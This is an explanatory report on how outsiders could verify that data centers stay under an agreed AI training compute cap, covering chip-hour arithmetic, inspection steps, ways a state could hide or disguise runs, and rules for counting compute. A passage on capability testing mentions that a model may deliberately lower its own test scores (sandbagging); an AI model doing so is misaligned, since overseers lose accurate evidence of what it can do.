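# Verifying that data centers do not run AI training above an agreed compute cap

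## What the rule forbids and what has to be checked

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. States could write one into a treaty, a government could impose one on the companies in its territory, or companies could agree on one among themselves. The reason for a cap is that the models trained with the most computation have tended to be the most capable, and so potentially the most dangerous. Outsiders need some way to check compliance, because they can't directly observe how much computation a training run uses, and rivals are unlikely to hold back on trust alone. Most proposals start with the specialised processors, or AI chips, in data centers, and involve checking where they are and what they are used for.

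### Training runs and the chips they use

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the process that sets them. Software passes examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers do this in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training comes first and gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adapts the model. A developer might train it further on medical scans, for example, or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers and penalises its bad ones. Inference is the use of the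 finished model, such as to answer a question, and leaves the weights unchanged.

The same chips can run inference, training and reinforcement learning, and the arithmetic is nearly the same for all three, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Inference sends data through the model in one direction. Training adds a pass back through the model to work out the corrections. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, since the model has to generate answers before they can be scored. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat it as the core difficulty that a large training run and other AI work both come down to basic arithmetic at the chip level.

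A visitor who walks through a hall of 10,000 chips learns what the site could do but very little about what it is doing. One company can use its chips for several purposes at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Total electricity use is weak evidence of training because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, climate simulation and financial modelling also draw heavy power for long periods. Finer power measurements may be more useful. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the rhythm of synchronized training shows up in simulated power readings.

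A verifier who knows that a site is training a model must still determine whether the training is legal. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that harmful and beneficial training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Under a compute cap, legal and illegal runs may share even their code and data. A run that stops just below the cap and one that continues past it can be identical until the last few days.

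### From a cap to a number of chips

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, regardless of how long the run lasts or how many chips share it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates one H100-equivalent with about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. By the same measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is roughly four-fifths of an H100.

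Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which is about what the most powerful systems of 2024 had needed, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. How much hardware is that? The conversion needs two assumptions, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, meaning the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. (Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.) The formula is

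chip-hours = cap ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

An H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization, performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Training with 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, which is 29 days at a site with 10,000 chips or 290 days at a site with 1,000.

Neither assumption is fixed. The peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at about 15,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. This works out to roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

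| Number format and utilization | H100-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Days on 10,000 chips | Days on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 9.3 million | 39 | 386 |
| 16-bit, 40% (running example) | 6.9 million | 29 | 290 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 5.6 million | 23 | 231 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 3.5 million | 14 | 145 |

The number format matters most here, and Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers. A cautious verifier would plan for the bottom row. The 16-bit case with 40% utilization is still a reasonable middle case, and later sections use it as the running example. Shorter numbers increase how much training each H100-equivalent can do in an hour, but they hardly change the number of H100-equivalents at a site, because most chips speed up by the same factor.

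This measure compares specifications on paper, and two sites with equal ratings can perform quite differently if one has less memory or slower links between its chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and links. Peak speed is good enough for a first estimate of how long a run would take.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative supply of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If they could all work on one model, they would reach the cap of 6.9 million H100-hours in under half an hour. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's median estimate, would need about four hours. A verifier has to detect a very small share of all computing, so verification depends heavily on accounting for nearly all of it.

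### What verification means, and against whom

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification can't provide certainty, because no inspector will ever prove that a forbidden run did not happen anywhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that verification can deter violations and let an honest party demonstrate its compliance. Responding to a violation once it is found is enforcement, which is a separate matter.

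Wasil and colleagues ask that warnings be reliable and arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. This is difficult in the running example, because a site with 10,000 chips can start and finish a forbidden run between two quarterly inspections. As Shavit notes, the owner of the resulting model can then copy its weights undetectably. Inspectors who come at intervals therefore need evidence that outlasts the run, which is why Shavit proposes that the chips keep logs.

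The difficulty of verification depends on who might cheat. Shavit assumes a covert adversary, a computer science term for a party that would gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Both a company and a state can fit that description, but they have very different means of cheating.

A government that checks a company on its own territory can require records and fine or prosecute those who falsify them. The company's employees can also report it. Moderately good technical measures may therefore be enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of inference chips that lack some of the operations needed for training. A highly competent adversary could probably work around the missing operations, but such chips could still be very useful in domestic regulation, where developers are less capable and more law-abiding.

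A rival state is harder to constrain than a company because it has physical access to the chips, professional hackers, and authority over the people who might otherwise reveal a violation. Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars on its AI projects and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. They warn that what companies do today to save money is a poor guide to what a state could do if it had to. If disguising a training run made it 20% slower, that may be a serious setback for a company, but a state with 10,000 chips could wait 35 days instead of 29. They therefore want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, which would stretch the 29 days to about eight years. This is a design target, and weaker measures can still help, especially in combination.

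When the adversary is a state, the verifier also has to worry about whether its instruments can be trusted. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) objects to one family of proposed tests because they run on the operator's hardware, which the verifier has no reason to trust. The operator, in turn, will wonder whether the inspectors' equipment is there to steal its models.

### Locate, exclude, verify

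Scher and Thiergart, who had an agreement between the United States and China in mind, divide the task into three steps. The first is to locate the AI chips. The second is to exclude facilities that could not support a large training run, so that nobody has to inspect them closely. The third is to verify that the remaining facilities are not carrying one out. If nearly all the chips are accounted for, and those that could break the rule are shown to be doing something else, few chips remain that could be used for a prohibited run.

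They would prefer an agreement that restricts dangerous AI development and use directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe). But nobody yet knows well enough what a safety case should contain, so it is hard to say how to check one. They chose a compute cap because the size of a pre-training run is measurable, already appears in regulation, and divides the checking methods neatly. They expect it to become a worse proxy for danger over time, as more of the danger comes from post-training and inference and as better algorithms get the same result from less compute. The choice seems sound for their purpose, since most of the methods would serve other rules as well, but a cap could be successfully verified and still fail to prevent dangerous AI.

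Each step can fail separately, and if the first fails, the other two never reach the chips that matter. A covert data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete the forbidden run in 29 days while every declared site passes inspection. Watching only the best-known companies is not enough, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem along similar lines and considers hidden capacity the part most likely to defeat a verifier as the relevant facilities get smaller. It concludes that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, and that if such sites stay hidden, the regime covers only the compute that its owners choose to disclose.

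The second step fails if the verifier excludes sites that matter from inspection. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 chips and is spread across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. An exclusion rule designed for single giant facilities would miss all 20. Spreading the work out is less efficient, but even if it cost 30% more, a state could easily afford it. The rule also has to define "incapable" over a stated period, because a site with 5,000 chips, though small next to today's largest, can reach 10^25 FLOP by itself in 58 days. Setting a very low threshold avoids both mistakes, but it means inspecting a great many universities and small firms that would never have trained anything forbidden.

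If the third step fails, an operator can break the rule in a declared building whose chips the inspectors have counted, either by passing the work off as something else or by hiding it in the gap between the compute declared and the compute the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job that an operator honestly declares as 10^25 FLOP may have involved 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips. A verifier who accepts such gaps without question leaves room for a hidden run half the size of the cap.

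Success at two steps does not make up for failure at the third. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem somewhat differently, separating declared from undeclared uses of compute, and argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. A cheater who can choose will take the route with the lowest chance of getting caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, the cheater would use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of detection.

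Even that may be too generous, because a cheater can also combine several small violations. In the running example, 4,000 hidden chips would supply 40% of the forbidden run in 29 days, and unexplained chip-hours at declared sites could supply the rest, provided the two groups of chips can work on one model. Neither part alone would exceed the cap. As a buffer, Baker and colleagues suggest that if a cheater has two places to hide violations, the verifier should look in each for violations half the size of the one it wants to rule out. By the same reasoning, with three places it would have to notice about 2.3 million missing H100-hours in any one of them.

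## Why training compute is used as a stand-in for risk

A compute cap is an indirect rule. Governments worry about what a model could do in the wrong hands, or outside anyone's control, and the amount of arithmetic that went into it is only a clue. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use the clue anyway. Their case comes down to four claims:

- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
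- More capable models can do more harm.
- A developer can work out a run's compute before it starts, and a regulator can know the figure before the model's release.
- Very large runs need many expensive chips, so outsiders have something to check.

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. They wanted a quick way to identify models that deserve a closer look, which is a milder use than a cap, and some of their best replies to critics hold for that use but not for a cap.

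### More compute, more capable models

Scaling laws are observed patterns in which a model's error on text it has not seen falls smoothly as training compute rises. Its practical abilities also improve, though less predictably.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise in score large enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start.

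Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two middling models is better. That weakness is tolerable in a rule aimed at the largest training runs, because compute is still a good guide to which models are at the frontier.

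The bigger problem is that the relationship moves. Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed by placing 179 models on one capability scale and assuming that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6. This result depends heavily on the choice of family, since Llama 2 alone gives a factor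 of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2–6 times a year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

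The table compounds these rates over three years to show how they would affect a cap that stayed at 10^25 FLOP. The last column starts from the running example of 10,000 H100s for 29 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^25 run could match after three years, in today's terms | H100s needed by then to match today's 10^25 model in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,250 |
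| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 46 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^28 FLOP | 10 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP | Less than 1 |

Ho's best guess is that, in three years, a training run within the cap could produce a model that would take a thousand times the cap to train today. The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate, but to hold capability steady they would have to lower it to 10^22 FLOP by then. Ten H100s could do that much training in a month, and no inspectorate will find every group of ten chips.

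A fixed cap would still slow things down. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, and a cap takes that growth away. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues find, and methods improve tenfold a year with or without a cap, the cap would remove roughly two-fifths of the progress expected in that time. (A cap of 10^25, about the frontier in 2024, would also start developers some way behind where they are now.)

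It might remove more than that, because the rates were measured in years when compute was growing fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, freezing the scale of training would also slow the improvement in methods.

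Ho takes the result seriously but doesn't consider it conclusive. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, and the implied rate of progress, 2.23 times a year, is well below his own best guess. He suspects that better data explains much of the difference. Under a cap on individual runs, developers could still improve their data and test new methods in runs too small to count. It seems safest to assume that algorithmic progress under a cap would be slower than it has been recently, but still fast enough to make a fixed cap obsolete within a few years.

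Heim and Koessler also argue that algorithmic progress is not a form of cheating, because at any given moment a developer who cuts a run's compute gets a weaker model, whatever methods the developer has. They are right, so compute can still be a way to identify the most advanced models of the day. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using it to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. But this argument doesn't solve the problem for a cap, which is meant to keep everyone below some absolute level of danger.

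### Capability added after pre-training

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, developers usually spent about 1% as much compute on fine-tuning a model as on pre-training it. These later stages could still improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the later stages used little compute and developers repeat them many times for each model.

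That advice no longer holds up well. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They now favored counting, by default, all computation that directly helps set the released model's weights. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an example. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 about a year of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4.5.

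Counting post-training compute toward the cap closes its most obvious gap. It also gives the verifier more to monitor, because reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than pre-training and is easier to distribute.

Training compute does not account for how the finished model is used. A model can do better than its training alone would suggest by making hundreds of attempts at a problem or reasoning at length before answering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that spends more compute on each answer. On those numbers, a model trained with a tenth of the permitted compute could have an ability the cap was meant to prevent.

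A model that relies on extra inference instead of more training needs additional chips for every use, so a regime that tracks chips can still limit to some extent how widely people use it. That limit helps much less when a single answer, such as a workable design for a weapon, would be enough to do the damage.

### More capable models, more harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities can be used for good or bad purposes, so a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. People also use better models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage.

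These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how capability relates to harm, as Mertens and colleagues did for compute and test scores. Heim and Koessler accept that risk depends on more than the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. A capability that is dangerous this year could be manageable in five years, once the flaws it exploits are gone.

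The case for caution is stronger for models larger than any yet trained, because their abilities are harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement by giving no credit until the whole answer is right. Even if they are right, the consequences can also be all-or-nothing, as when an attacker's code either works or doesn't.

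The first of two objections is that small models can be dangerous. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose ones do, and the quality of their data matters more. The United States once set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In the running example, 100 H100s would reach that in 29 days. Developers can also make small models from large ones by distillation, training the small model on the large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

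Heim and Koessler would leave narrow models to other laws, and a compute cap has to do the same. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, is harder to deal with. A cap that stops anyone from training stronger models also limits what distilled models can learn, but for years developers could go on legally distilling the models that already exceed the cap.

The other objection is that a cap may forbid a large run that is safe. A developer might show, with good tests and strong security, that a model trained with 10^26 operations would be harmless and useful in medicine, and a cap below that level would still forbid it. Heim and Koessler's position supports the developer, since they hold that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a model needs. They make an exception for precautions that a developer can drop later if they prove unnecessary. A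 defender of the cap could call it such a precaution, but this is convincing only if the agreement includes a way to lift it.

To decide when to lift the cap, the parties would need evidence about the model itself, and that evidence is hard to get and hard to trust. The best argument for counting compute is that the alternatives are worse.

### Why compute is easier to check than danger

A regulator can learn much more about a model's risk by testing its capabilities than by measuring its training compute. But a model can't be tested until it is at least partly trained, and by then someone may have copied it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and small changes in how the tester phrases a question can change the result. Developers can choose tests that make the model look safe, and either they or the model can deliberately lower its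 scores, which researchers call sandbagging. In an agreement between rival states, testers would also need access to the other side's models, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts a run's compute for the quality of its methods. In principle, this would solve the problem of algorithmic progress. But it requires agreement on a performance test, and it reveals how good a developer's methods are. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

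Training compute does much better on these points. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has a strong incentive to estimate accurately because the run costs millions of dollars. At $1.80 per H100-hour, which Heim and Koessler call an optimistic price, the chips for the running example cost about $12.5 million. A cloud company renting out the chips can confirm how many hours a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

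Both advantages are weaker for the agreement considered here. A state that owns its data centers has no cloud company to vouch for it, and $12.5 million is a trivial sum for a government or for any of several hundred companies. The 10,000 H100s are less than a tenth of a percent of the world's supply, which weakens the argument that large runs are easy to check because they need a scarce resource. The compute available per dollar also doubles roughly every two years. The scarcity argument is much stronger for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would take a million H100s the same 29 days to reach. A higher cap is therefore easier to verify, but it leaves more room for dangerous models.

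### What existing laws do with compute

Several governments have written compute into law, though always as a trigger for duties.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first regulation to use a training compute threshold. It required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. The order also covered companies that hosted computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

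The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

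In the United States, the states have taken over the regulation of large AI models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of these models must publish reports on them and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register and publish a safety framework. Registration opened in November 2026. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest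 on outside checks. Its law requires annual independent audits of safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

Even this mild use of compute has had prominent critics. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that defined the models it covered partly by compute. He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues in response that thresholds are the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation. That seems right for laws like these, because the alternative is to examine every model for danger, including thousands that are plainly not dangerous.

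None of these laws prohibits a training run because of its size. Under the EU Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, whereas under the cap in the running example, the same developer would have broken an international agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish "strict" thresholds, which prohibit training above them, from "regulated" thresholds, which require a license or monitoring. The treaty proposals they compare set the strict threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

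Wrongly catching a harmless model has worse consequences under a cap than under the EU's threshold. Under the EU's threshold, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and may be able to argue for an exemption. Under a cap, the model doesn't get built. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, and a ban is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be. Someone could therefore accept all their arguments for compute thresholds and still reasonably reject a cap.

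A compute cap also creates a stronger incentive to cheat than a reporting rule does. A company that hides a run to avoid a report gains little and risks a fine and a scandal, while a state that hides a forbidden run might gain a model that no rival has. Existing reporting laws therefore offer little practice in verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to discover unreported runs.

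### Other rules, and what a verifier would have to see

Compute is a crude proxy for risk, and several people have proposed alternative rules. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, compares several ways to slow AI development in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Scher and Thiergart's preferred rule, approval of a safety case, belongs in the same comparison. The rules differ greatly in how much access to a developer's work they would give outsiders.

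| Rule | What the verifier has to see |
|---|---|
| Compute cap | Where the chips are, roughly what kind of work they do, and how much of it goes into any one model |
| Approval before a large training run | The same, plus the plan and evidence offered for approval |
| Development only under an approved safety case | The same, plus the model, its test results and how the developer uses it |
| Limit on the share of compute spent on AI research | The purpose of nearly all the work on nearly all the chips |
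| Delay before a developer uses a new model internally | Which model each job is running, and for whom |

Requiring approval before training is the option most similar to a compute cap. The verifier has to rule out unapproved runs, so it has to search for hidden or disguised training, as it would under a cap. Someone also has to read the applications, but a separate body could do that, and the inspectors in the data centers wouldn't need to know what the applications contained.

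Verifying a safety case requires much more, because its claims concern the model and what people do with it. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in checking tests of another country's model: confirming that the right model is being tested, keeping each side's secrets from the other, and ensuring that the tests work. Special hardware that runs only code approved by both sides may eventually help with the first two, but the third will require advances in the science of testing. If the safety case also sets conditions on use, the verifier has to monitor every running copy of the model, and one stolen or hidden copy would defeat that monitoring.

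Lifland favors capping the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research, at 10% for example, because this would slow algorithmic progress. He argues that if an agreement only delays training runs, unused improvements pile up. They could cause a sudden burst of progress when runs resume, or leak to rivals in the meantime.

It is also harder to check than a cap. The verifier would have to tell AI research from safety research and from serving customers, yet a team that trains a model to study how models deceive people may run the same software as a team that trains one to sell. Ordinary inference would also be suspect, because a company could pose as a customer of its own publicly available model, have it design experiments, and use the results internally. Lifland proposes that auditors verify regular reports of how each company uses its compute, which would require much more access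 than counting chips and classifying jobs.

Of the rules in the table, the compute cap is the least intrusive, but it also tracks danger least well. A limit on research handles improvements in methods better, and a safety case handles nearly every other problem better, but both would require rival states to show each other things they now guard closely. Still, the preparatory work is much the same for all of these rules. Lifland's best guess is that almost every proposal requires verifying both how much compute exists and what it is being used for, since the obvious way to break any of the rules is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

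## What counts toward the total and where proposals set the cap

Nobody can enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP until the parties agree on which operations count toward it. Developers rarely publish their totals, and those who do seldom explain how they calculated them. Erben and colleagues provide the most detailed guidance on counting, but they wrote it for the EU's AI Act, and several of their rules would need to be stricter to support a ban.

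### Two ways to count

One method works from the model and its data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the pass forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter (that is, per weight), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice as many. That makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

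The formula holds for a dense transformer, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step that compares each token with the others in a text. This omission makes little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

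The other method works from the hardware, and is the earlier formula for chip-hours turned round:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Suppose an operator declares a dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The site's records show the same usage as the running example: 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 29 days, which comes to 10^25 FLOP. The two counts agree to within 5%.

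Real counts agree less well. For 23 models with enough published detail to calculate both the hardware count and the model count, Erben and colleagues report that the two differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. The difference depends a lot on how "utilization" is defined. Developers usually calculate it from the number of tokens their chips process per second, which captures only useful work and makes the hardware count follow the model count closely. A verifier who measures how busy the chips are will get a higher figure.

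The main reason is repeated work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the count from six operations to eight, a third more. Attention adds further operations, as does redoing work lost when chips crash and training resumes from the last saved copy. In total, the chips could plausibly have performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a run declared at 10^25.

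Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both counts and average them. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, but here either gives about 1.2 × 10^25. Averaging is reasonable for a reporting rule, but under a cap it would reward an operator for understating either count. It seems safer to apply the cap to the model count, which developers can plan for, and require the operator to explain any excess in the chip count.

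They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, 20% is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what one of the treaties described below would allow for an entire model.

Operators could also understate their compute by misreporting the number format they used. Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its format, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well. But an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an operator who trained in 8-bit and declared 16-bit would halve the operation count estimated from the hardware. When formats are mixed, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the shortest, which may overstate the total.

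### Which operations belong to a model

Both formulas count the operations in a single run. It is harder to decide which runs belong to a model. A definition tight enough to enforce might read:

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to set its weights, set the weights of any model it was built from, and generate training examples for it. These operations count no matter who performed them, where or when.

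A rule that only forbids single training runs above 10^25 FLOP misses training split across several runs. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells it to another, which trains it with 9 × 10^24 more. Neither run breaks the rule, but the model has been trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. To close this gap, the model's earlier training has to count toward the cap, so that the buyer starts at 9 × 10^24. The EU has a similar rule for smaller versions of a model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute used to train the original counts as well as the compute used to shrink it. But if earlier training counts, nobody could legally train a model further once it exceeds the cap, not even a hospital adding a few medical records. A treaty would need a separate allowance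 for such models.

Training in stages over several years raises the same problem with a single owner. An operator who adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model each year passes 10^25 in the fourth year without doing a large run. The total therefore can't reset, and the verifier has to keep records for as long as anyone might train the weights further. A drawback is that a company that keeps updating a model will eventually have to stop or start again from scratch.

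Counting only the operations that change a model's weights can miss nearly all the compute used in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11, so this count would leave out more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues count the self-play, because the games depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different one. That is the right rule, but outsiders will struggle to apply it. Chips that generate practice answers are doing ordinary inference, so the verifier has to find out whether the answers are used for training.

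Erben and colleagues draw the line at synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model. They would leave out the cost of generating it, because developers can reuse it for other models, much like text written by people, and because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. The European Commission (2025) took a different view in its guidelines on the AI Act, which count synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. (The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.)

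For a cap, the Commission's approach is better, because generating training data can take a lot of compute. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on the remaining trillion tokens takes another 3 × 10^23. A literal cap of 10^25 FLOP would count only the training, which is 3% of the limit, even though the whole project used more than twice the limit.

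Also counting the compute used to train the model that generated the data would go too far, since public text now contains a lot of AI output and almost any new model would have to include some other model's training compute in its total. A workable compromise might be to count data that a developer generates or commissions for a model and exclude text that was already public. An operator could still claim that commissioned data was already public, and no counting rule will prevent that.

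Merging several models into one can be as simple as averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation, so a cap applied literally would count almost nothing for the merged model. If three teams each use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to specialise a base model trained with 4 × 10^24, and the results are merged, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the three specialisations, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. When existing models become parts of a mixture-of-experts model, however, they would count only the largest part, even if ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each went in. They admit that developers could use this to hide compute, but they saw no evidence that it would become common. A ban on training above the cap would give developers a reason to try, so a treaty should add up the parts here too, even though the sum will overstate how capable the merged model is.

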